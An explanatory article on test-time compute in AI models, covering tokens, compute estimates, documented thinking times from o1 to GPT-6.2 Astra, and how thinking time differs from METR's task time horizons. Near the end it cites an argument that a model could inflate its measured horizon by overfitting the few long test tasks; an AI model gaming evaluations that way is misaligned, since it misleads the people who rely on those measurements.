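# AI reasoning time: the rise from 20 to 200 minutes and the trend in test-time compute

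## What does it mean for an AI model to think for 20 or 200 minutes?

Test-time compute is the computation that a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. People mostly use the term for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which work by writing text. In 2024 these models usually answered within seconds. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, now sometimes compute for minutes, hours or days before they answer. A model's thinking time is the clock time between receiving a task and giving its final answer. One claim about recent progress is that this time rose from about 20 minutes to 200 or more.

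"Thinking" is a conventional term in the field. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking such terms literally: a "reasoning model" is one that writes out intermediate steps before its answer, whether or not anything in the process resembles human reasoning. A model that thinks for 20 or 200 minutes spends most of that time writing.

### Tokens and chains of thought

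A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often a word or part of one. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." A common scheme keeps "beautiful" and "summer" whole but splits the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". This scheme is a compromise between whole words, which would require an impractically large vocabulary that still lacked some words, and single letters, which would make every text much longer to process. For OpenAI's models, a token averages about 0.75 words, according to *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development.

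Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product with one factor per token, each depending on everything before it:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

A model writes slowly because each token depends on the ones before it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) divides a model's work into two stages. During "prefill", the model processes all the tokens of the question in parallel. During "decoding", it produces the output one token at a time.

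Writing more can still help a model answer correctly. *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a September 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of 2+5+4+5−12+7−5. This exact sum probably never appeared in the model's training data, so a model that must answer immediately has little to base its answer on. It can instead write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, starting with 2+5=7 and then 7+4=11. Each step is a small sum of a familiar kind, and its result becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token. After six steps, the model reaches the answer, 6.

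*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a sense of how much models depend on chain of thought. Redwood had models answer questions from 43 benchmarks without it. OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.5 was 50% reliable on questions that take a human only about three minutes.

Chains of thought are older than reasoning models. By 2024, most language models already wrote out a few steps when given a hard problem, but they had learned mainly by imitating text, and long chains tended to go wrong. In an example from Understanding AI, a model with a 2% chance of error at each step gets through a 50-step problem without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Reasoning models are trained largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer instead of a close imitation. After this training,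 they write longer chains and often correct their own mistakes along the way.

OpenAI's o1 popularised the approach in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with R1 and a published training recipe. The newsletter tested o1 on a seating plan for fifteen wedding guests, many of whom refused to sit with certain others. GPT-4o, a conventional model, filled three tables, got stuck and gave an invalid plan anyway. o1 spent 35 seconds rearranging the guests and found a plan that worked. Waits of 30 or 60 seconds were unusual enough at the time that the article warned readers about them.

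Developers have since made the amount of thinking adjustable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, has three model sizes, each with five or six settings for reasoning effort, as Raschka describes. A model's thinking time therefore varies with the setting and the task, and any figure in minutes needs to specify both.

### Test-time compute and training compute

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how likely the model is to produce each token. The developer pays for this once, before release. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ of them and cost around $500 million, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Training compute figures usually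 cover only the final run, not the experiments that led up to it.

Test-time compute is used separately for each task. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines test-time scaling as the use of additional, controllable computation while the model's parameters stay frozen. A long chain of thought therefore doesn't change the model, and when another user asks the same question, the model has to reason through it again from the start.

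The survey's definition also covers more than one long chain of thought. The extra computation can go into several attempts at the same problem, a search through partial solutions, rounds of checking, or calls to tools such as a program that runs code. Software around the model, called a scaffold, often organises this work by giving the model tools and memory or coordinating several copies of it. The abstract of Brown's 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, lists longer chains of thought, scaffolds and multi-agent methods as the ways more computation now raises performance. Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to 'Think'?* likens test-time compute to making an exam open-book, as opposed to extending the time limit. The comparison fits added checks and tools well, but it fits a longer chain of thought less well, because that gives the model little besides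 more time.

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between training and test-time compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats this as the central problem in the area. One kind of compute can partly replace the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much test-time compute. But models with more training score higher at any given test-time budget, so the best results still require both.

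### From tokens to minutes and operations

Two rough formulas connect what a model writes to the time and the computation it uses:

thinking time ≈ tokens written ÷ tokens per second + time spent waiting for tools

computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The second formula has a factor of 2 because each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. It counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose parameters are public, has about 1 trillion of them and activates 32 billion per token.

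Consider, as a hypothetical example, a model that writes 50 tokens per second, has 100 billion active parameters, reasons in a single chain and never waits for a tool. These assumptions are plausible. In May 2026, Epoch AI found speeds of roughly 30 to 60 tokens per second in spot checks of leading models. Epoch AI also assumed 100 billion active parameters for GPT-4o, a deliberately high estimate, as OpenAI does not publish the actual number.

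| | 20 minutes at 50 tokens/s | 200 minutes at 50 tokens/s | 100 minutes at 100 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 60,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Approximate words | 45,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| Operations | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

In 20 minutes of uninterrupted writing, a model produces enough text to fill a short novel, and in 200 minutes, enough to fill several long ones. As the last column shows, doubling the speed halves the minutes, but the number of tokens and the amount of computation stay the same.

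Even 200 minutes of thinking by the model in the table uses only about one four-billionth of the computation that went into training Grok 4. But ChatGPT's users were sending about a billion messages a day in early 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ operations. At that rate, ordinary answers would take almost 14 years to use as much computation as Grok 4's training. If every message set off 200 minutes of thinking by the model in the table, reaching the same total would take a little over four days.

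The second formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Epoch AI gives its cost per token as

2 × (dₖ + dᵥ) × context length × heads × layers

where "heads" and "layers" count the repeated parts of the network that do this work, and dₖ and dᵥ are the sizes of the lists of numbers that each head handles. The model's design fixes all of these except the context length, which is the amount of text so far. The cost of attention per token therefore rises in proportion to the length of the text, and the total over a long chain rises with its square. Estimates for long inputs to GPT-4o show the effect: Epoch AI put a question with 10,000 tokens of input at about 2.5 watt-hours and one with 100,000 at almost 40, so ten times the text took about sixteen times the energy. For a single chain of 600,000 tokens, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations is a lower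 bound, and the true ratio between 200 minutes and 20 is more than ten.

Such a chain also has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. The first o1 model had a window of 128,000 tokens, which is enough for the 20-minute chain but far too small for the 200-minute one. As of spring 2026, the current models Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accept up to a million tokens.

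Speed is partly a commercial choice. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Fast mode*, describes a higher-priced option that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, which would cut 200 minutes to as little as 80. A common technique for faster output is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses in one pass. Providers also serve many users from the same chips at once, and beyond a certain number each extra user slows down the output for everyone else, so a model can take longer at busy times without writing more tokens.

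### Four readings of "20 to 200 minutes"

"Thinking for 20 or 200 minutes" could refer to clock time, tokens, cost, or the time a skilled human would need for the same task. A tenfold rise in one need not mean a tenfold rise in the others. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that researchers who report a budget should state its unit, whether that is tokens, calls to a checking program or clock time, and should keep quantities separate if they can't be converted into one another.

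The literal reading is clock time, which is also the easiest to measure. It includes everything that happens while the user waits. The model in the table would write 600,000 tokens in 200 minutes if it wrote the whole time, but only 300,000 if it were repairing software and spent half of those minutes waiting for test programs to finish.

Token counts track the amount of work more closely than minutes do. Within one model, they are a fair proxy for computation, apart from the extra computation that attention requires. They are less reliable for comparing models, since by the simple formula a token from Kimi K2.6 takes about a third of the operations of a token from a model with 100 billion active parameters. More tokens also don't always take more minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) distinguishes serial use of a token budget, where one agent keeps working for longer, from parallel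 use, where several runs raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Ten copies of the model in the table, each writing 60,000 tokens at the same time, use up the 200-minute token budget in 20 minutes. The "Ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model in Raschka's example, already works partly in this way, using four subagents to speed up work at an effort level similar to that of the "Max" setting.

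The cost of a model's thinking also depends on token prices. OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists GPT-5.6 Sol's fast mode at $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard rate, for short-context requests under promotional pricing. At the standard rate, 60,000 tokens cost $1.20 and 600,000 cost $12; in fast mode, 600,000 cost $24. Output in long-context requests costs 50% more. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, so the bill can shrink over time even if a model writes ten times as much.

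The human length of a task describes the task rather than the machine's effort. Researchers use it to define a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A horizon of 200 minutes does not determine how long the model itself takes. In one of OpenAI's 2024 demonstrations, o1 wrote a small program to rearrange a table of numbers, which Understanding AI thought might take a human programmer 30 minutes. o1 wrote about 800 words of reasoning before it produced the program, which would take a little over 20 seconds at 50 tokens per second.

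## Have frontier models gone from 20 to 200 minutes of thinking?

The figures of 20 and 200 minutes have no known source, so the claim can only be checked against documented cases. Those cases show a tenfold rise in the length of the longest runs and a roughly tenfold rise in the computation OpenAI uses on a hard mathematical problem. They don't show a similar rise in the usual wait for an answer. Users of ChatGPT's Pro mode, which uses more computation per question than the standard modes, typically waited about 20 minutes in June 2025 and about 10 minutes a year later.

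### Seconds, minutes, hours

The closest public statements to the claim come from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. On September 12, 2024, the day OpenAI first released o1, Brown wrote that it "thinks for seconds" and that the company was aiming for versions that would think for hours, days or weeks. In the same post, quoted in Thompson (2024), he asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In a later podcast interview, excerpted in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown spoke of going from three minutes of thinking to three hours (a sixtyfold rise), then three days, then three weeks, and named the rising expense as one of two concerns.

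In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. Brown said that o1 had thought for seconds, Deep Research (a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes a report) for minutes and the new model for hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) gave o3 as the example of a model that thinks for minutes and added that scaffolds now run for days or weeks.

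These lists are a fair guide to what was possible at each date, but they don't follow one kind of system or one task. o1 and o3 were products that any subscriber could use. Deep Research spent part of its time fetching web pages, the IMO model was a research project, and a scaffold can string many model runs together.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the time horizon of o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes and that of GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures are similar in size to those given for thinking time, but they measure how long the work takes humans.

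### Waiting times for released models

"Seconds" was a fair description of how long o1 took on exam questions. Po-Shen Loh, a mathematics professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gave it an undergraduate exam in March 2025. According to Thompson, o1 solved every problem in less than a minute, for about five cents each. The fastest student with a perfect score needed 30 minutes for the whole exam. On a Dutch high-school mathematics exam, the early version o1-preview took around 10 minutes for the full paper and scored 76 out of 76.

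Puzzles took much longer. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, tried o1 on 400 of them. The run took 70 hours, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o, according to its *OpenAI o1 results*. If the puzzles ran one at a time, o1 averaged 10.5 minutes per puzzle and GPT-4o averaged 4.5 seconds. The o1 average is only a rough guide, because the 70 hours may include delays unrelated to thinking, such as limits on how many requests a customer could send. Even so, the first reasoning model could probably already spend minutes on a task, so a trend that starts at "seconds" exaggerates the growth since then.

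o3 followed in April 2025. One user exported a full ChatGPT history and found that o3's longest stretch of thinking was about six minutes. The second longest, at 5 minutes 42 seconds, was for a question about which technologies in history had become too cheap to meter. The user's blog post, *Analyze ChatGPT thinking time*, invited readers who had got past seven minutes to share their prompts.

The 20-minute figure fits o3-pro best. OpenAI released it in June 2025 as a version of o3 that used far more computation per question. McKay Wrigley, an early user, posted times for four requests, which ranged from about 19 to 26 minutes and averaged a little under 23. Two other users each waited 13 minutes, one for an answer to a trivial question about a social media post and the other for edits to an essay. If easy requests took that long too, the wait depended at least partly on how OpenAI had set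 up the product, not just on the difficulty of the question.

A year later, the wait in Pro mode was shorter. In June 2026, the South Korean technology news site Digital Today relayed user reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, which typically finished a task in about 10 minutes, was suddenly taking 20 to 40 minutes on some tasks and more than an hour on others. Users also noticed better results, for example in web design and 3D games, and suspected that OpenAI was privately testing GPT-5.6 on their accounts. If they were right, a switch to a new model could suddenly make some tasks take six times as long.

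OpenAI can also shorten the wait. In a thread on the company's forum, *ChatGPT 5.4 Pro Standard Mode*, a user reported that responses had become about four times faster, or more. The original poster asked whether the change was normal variation, a different configuration or a decline in the model's reasoning. Response time alone isn't enough to tell, because faster hardware and less thinking both shorten the wait.

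Product names also make reported waits ambiguous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the GPT-6.2 update covers the Instant and Thinking options, but Pro still runs the older GPT-6 Pro, so a wait reported for "GPT-6" could belong to either version.

### Research systems and record runs

Runs of several hours first appeared in contests. OpenAI's IMO model worked under the same conditions as the students, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Scientific American reported that it solved five of the six problems and that three former IMO medallists graded its proofs. Each session has three problems, so the model had an average of 90 minutes for each if it took them in turn, and up to 270 if it worked on all three at once. The model may have used less time than these contest limits allowed. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally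 Solving Elite-Level Math*, a summary of an interview with the researchers, attributes the result to scaling test-time compute "from seconds to hours".

Another OpenAI model, from the same reinforcement learning system, came second in the finals of a programming contest run by the Japanese company AtCoder. It wrote code for nearly ten hours without a break, according to The Decoder.

AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 Completes a Single Task After Nearly 8 Hours of Continuous Reasoning* describes a user's 2026 session log in which GPT-5.4, a released model, worked for 7 hours 50 minutes before it delivered an answer. The article puts a long run of Deep Research in early 2025 at 5 to 10 minutes. That would be at least a 47-fold rise, though the 2026 figure comes from one user's log.

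The nearest match to 200 minutes comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's results on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computation equivalent to roughly three hours (180 minutes) of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That is about eight times Wrigley's average for o3-pro. But the figure measures computation rather than elapsed time, so the model may have run for more or less than three hours. OpenAI also did not specify in the announcement which Pro model it used for the comparison.

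Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that three hours of Pro thinking amounts to very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. They conclude that OpenAI cannot have used the swarms of 10,000 agents it had used for earlier work.

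The estimate of 1 million to 20 million tokens is too high for a single chain of thought at ordinary speeds. At 50 tokens per second, one chain produces 540,000 tokens in three hours. Reaching 1 million would take about two parallel chains, and 20 million would take 37. Pro mode may run several chains in parallel, OpenAI may have much faster hardware for it, or the top of the range may be too high.

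The average covers only problems on which the model made progress. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. If the model spent as long on each of the others, it used about 32 hours of Pro thinking per published result. OpenAI also stated that one successful proof, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the proof needed far more than three hours.

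For other recent models, the available figure is a time limit. In September 2026, Epoch AI and the University of Manchester published FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Every model had up to $300 and 72 hours for each attempt, according to 3DM's *OpenAI强力新模型！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved two problems within those limits and three more in extra experiments with larger budgets, while four other leading models solved none. The standard test of GPT-6 Astra cost about $20,000, close to the maximum of $20,400 for 68 attempts, so most attempts probably ended when the money ran out, and the model may rarely have used its full 72 hours.

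In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took 94 minutes of clock time to produce the first machine-checked proof of a 2006 theorem by the mathematician Agata Smoktunowicz (Faisal, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*). The theorem concerns how fast certain algebraic systems can grow. The published route to a proof hit a dead end, and the model devised its own. The task was the only one in a benchmark of 56 research-level problems that separated GPT-6.2 Astra from its closest rivals, so 94 minutes is probably not typical of the benchmark.

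The table lists these cases by date. It leaves out OpenAI's 88-hour run on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

| Date | System | Task | Thinking time | Reported by | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | o1 | 400 ARC puzzles | 10.5 min each on average, if run in turn | ARC Prize | One released model |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview | Dutch school exam | About 10 min for the whole exam | Thompson | One released model |
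| Early 2025 | Deep Research | Reports from web searches | 5–10 min for a long run | AI Productivity | Released agent with web access |
| March 2025 | o1 | University exam | Under 1 min per problem | Loh, quoted by Thompson | One released model |
| 2025 | o3 | One user's entire chat history | About 6 min at the longest | *Analyze ChatGPT thinking time* | One released model |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | Everyday and professional requests | 13–26 min | Early users | Released Pro mode |
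| July 2025 | Unreleased OpenAI model | IMO problems | At most 90 min each, if taken in turn | The Decoder | Research model without tools |
| July 2025 | Unreleased OpenAI model | AtCoder finals | Nearly 600 min | The Decoder | Research model |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 | A single task | 470 min | AI Productivity, from a user's log | Released model |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Users' usual tasks | About 10 min; 20 to over 60 min in a suspected test | Digital Today | Released Pro mode |
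| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unsolved Erdős problems | Limit of 4,320 min | 3DM | Released model with a budget |
| Oct 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | Open problems in mathematics | Computation worth about 180 min of Pro | OpenAI | Mostly a single agent |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Machine-checked proof | 94 min | Faisal | Released model |

People tend to post about unusually long runs, and few log ordinary ones. The table is therefore better evidence of what models can do than of what users normally experience.

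### Tokens per answer

Token counts avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on hardware speed. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that, on Epoch AI's benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking, an optional mode in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons at length before it answers, multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. The combined factor is 20 to 60.

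Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so the rise took only about four months. Most of it came from the new extended thinking option, and a user who left that off would have seen only the two- to threefold increase.

The gap between easy and hard tasks is far larger. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, according to Thompson's price list, so Loh's five cents per exam problem would buy about 830 tokens. The range for one of the October 2026 results, 1 to 20 million tokens, is 1,200 to 24,000 times as much. This comparison shows how much computation a model can now use on an open research problem. A new model wouldn't necessarily write thousands of times more on Loh's exam, which is a very different task.

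Newer models often use fewer tokens on the same task. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites Epoch AI's data on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, used 43 million tokens in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with 5 million, almost 90% fewer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.4 on three coding tests while using fewer tokens on each. One of those tests consists of tasks that take humans a median of about 20 hours.

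This may help explain why waits in Pro mode did not grow. If each new model needs fewer tokens for a familiar request, users get the answer sooner, and long runs come from harder requests and higher settings.

### How fast would a tenfold rise be?

A growth factor over a period converts into a doubling time as follows:

doubling time = months elapsed × log 2 ÷ log(growth factor)

A tenfold rise is about 3.3 doublings. Thinking time therefore doubled every 3.6 months if the rise took 12 months, or every 7.2 months if it took 24. Starting from 200 minutes, another year of growth would bring thinking time to 2,000 minutes (33 hours) at the faster rate, or about 630 minutes (10.5 hours) at the slower one.

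Only a few of the documented cases are similar enough to compare in this way:

| Comparison | Start | End | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wait in ChatGPT's Pro mode | About 23 min, June 2025 | About 10 min, June 2026 | Fell by more than half | None |
| Longest reported run of a released OpenAI model | 26 min, June 2025 | 470 min, 2026 | 18-fold | About 3 months, if a year apart |
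| Time per problem in difficult mathematics | At most 90 min, July 2025 | 94 min, November 2026 | Little or none | None |
| o3-pro's wait against the Pro-equivalent computation of the October results | About 23 min, June 2025 | 180 min, October 2026 | 8-fold | 5.3 months |

The length of the longest runs has increased well over tenfold, but the growth rate depends on two individual reports. A single longer o3-pro session in 2025 would lower it considerably.

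In difficult mathematics, the clock time per problem hardly changed while the problems became much harder, from olympiad problems for students to a research theorem. This comparison is also loose, because the first figure is a contest average that assumes the model worked on one problem at a time, while the second comes from a single selected success. If the IMO model worked on three problems at once, it had up to 270 minutes for each, and the time per problem may even have fallen.

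The last row comes closest to "20 to 200 minutes", but its result depends on which o3-pro wait is the starting point. Starting from 26 minutes gives a sevenfold rise and a doubling time of 5.7 months, while starting from 13 minutes gives a fourteenfold rise and a doubling time of 4.2 months. The row also compares the wait for a commercial product with the computation used by an internal research model. Someone subscribed to Pro mode throughout this period would not have seen their waits grow eightfold.

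A doubling time also assumes steady growth, which two data points can't establish. Growth can be uneven, as in the Claude counts, where output rose two- to threefold from one model to the next and another 10- to 20-fold when the user turned on extended thinking.

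## Is thinking time the same as the length of task a model can do?

No, the length of task a model can do, called its time horizon, is measured by how long a skilled person would need for the task, however long the model takes. The two are easy to confuse because time horizons rose from about 20 minutes to more than 200 between autumn 2024 and the second half of 2025. The claim that reasoning time rose from 20 to 200 minutes fits this rise better than it fits any record of waiting times.

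METR's chart of horizons is widely known. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting screenshots of it on X. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review found that people often misinterpreted the chart. METR's page of regular estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, rejects the idea that a horizon is the time an agent can work on its own.

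### How METR measures a horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. The people timed were professionals with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task (√(1 × 4) = 2).

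Each model then attempts every task about eight times, inside a scaffold that gives it tools. Software scores the attempts automatically, and METR converts each score to a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so the probability of success is 50%.

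Suppose that a hypothetical model attempts seven tasks eight times each:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability on the fitted curve | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

With logarithms to base 2, the best fit has β ≈ 0.6 and h = 120 minutes, so the model's 50% horizon is two hours. For 80% success, the input to σ must be about 1.39, so log₂(h/t) = 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3. The 80% horizon is 120 / 2^2.3, or about 24 minutes.

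Real models show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. According to tdo, METR originally put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

The model in the example would have the same two-hour horizon whether each attempt took five minutes or five hours.

A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR explains that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

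### When horizons passed 20 and 200 minutes

In January 2026, METR re-estimated many of its horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks and published the old and new estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The table gives the estimates in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

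| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 (4–18) | 5 (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | Not re-estimated in January |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
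| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not estimated | About 720 (318–3,960) |

GPT-4o was well below 20 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well above. Steady growth between the two would put the 20-minute mark in September or October 2024, around the time OpenAI released o1-preview.

The date when models passed 200 minutes depends on the set of tasks. On the original set, Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model in the table to pass it, in November 2025, but on the revised set GPT-5 had already done so in August. The tenfold rise therefore took about 14 months on the original set and about 10 on the revised one. The intervals make the date even less certain, since o3's reaches 201 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's starts at 170. Claude Opus 4.6 is the first model in the table whose whole interval is above 200.

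Estimates of the doubling time also depend on the period measured. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, which would make a tenfold rise take almost two years. For models released since 2023, METR puts the doubling time at 165 days on the original tasks and 131 on the revised ones. For models released since 2024, the figures are 109 and 89 days, and at 89 days a tenfold rise takes less than ten months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024. Growth has probably sped up since 2019, but the pace over a single year is hard to estimate from a handful of models.

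Horizons have since gone far beyond 200 minutes. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so "20 to 200 minutes" is about a year out of date as a description of horizons.

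### How long models take compared with people

METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully. They look up fewer things and often write a program in one go instead of bit by bit. METR doesn't publish exact times, because they vary a lot with the setup and the company running the model. If a model with a 200-minute horizon worked five times faster than a person, it would finish a task that takes the person 200 minutes in 40 minutes.

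The ratio of human time to model time varies widely between cases. By a rough estimate, o1 worked out its program for rearranging a table 90 times faster than a programmer would have. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's model may have taken as long as the students. These are single examples. METR's figure of "several times faster" also excludes failed attempts, on which a model can spend a long time and produce nothing useful.

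A model can also think for hours about something that is short by METR's definition. For example, METR counts 1,000 mathematics problems that take a person one hour each as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could easily share the work. A model might need days to solve them all, but its success would only be evidence of a one-hour horizon. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

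Some questions, such as the open mathematical problems in OpenAI's October 2026 release, have no length that can be measured in human time. Nobody had solved them before, so METR would have had no successful human times to average.

Ability can even rise while running time falls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated running times for OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

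Thinking time still affects the horizon a model can reach. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that tasks that take people longer also tend to require more tokens, and without a chain of thought, even GPT-5.5 can handle only very short questions. METR stops each attempt at a limit on tokens and time. If the limit is too low, the model fails tasks it could have finished and its measured horizon is too short, so METR checks after the runs whether the model had enough tokens. Each published horizon therefore applies to a particular scaffold and budget, even though the budget doesn't appear in the formula.

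Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and to better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. They read 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4. More persistence might have turned some of these into successes, although o1's failures were on harder tasks. A longer horizon can come from using the same time better, from working for longer, or from both.

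### How reliable are the horizons?

The largest problem is the shortage of long tasks. The revised set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the other 26. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours. The original set had 14 tasks of at least eight hours, half of them from a single benchmark, RE-Bench. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a model could gain a much longer horizon by getting these right through luck or overfitting (doing well on specific test tasks without a matching gain in general ability).

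METR acknowledges the problem and, since May 2026, has marked horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on these tasks. The November update adds longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times for them are also estimates. A figure of "about a work week" is therefore much less certain than the figures of one or two hours from early 2025.

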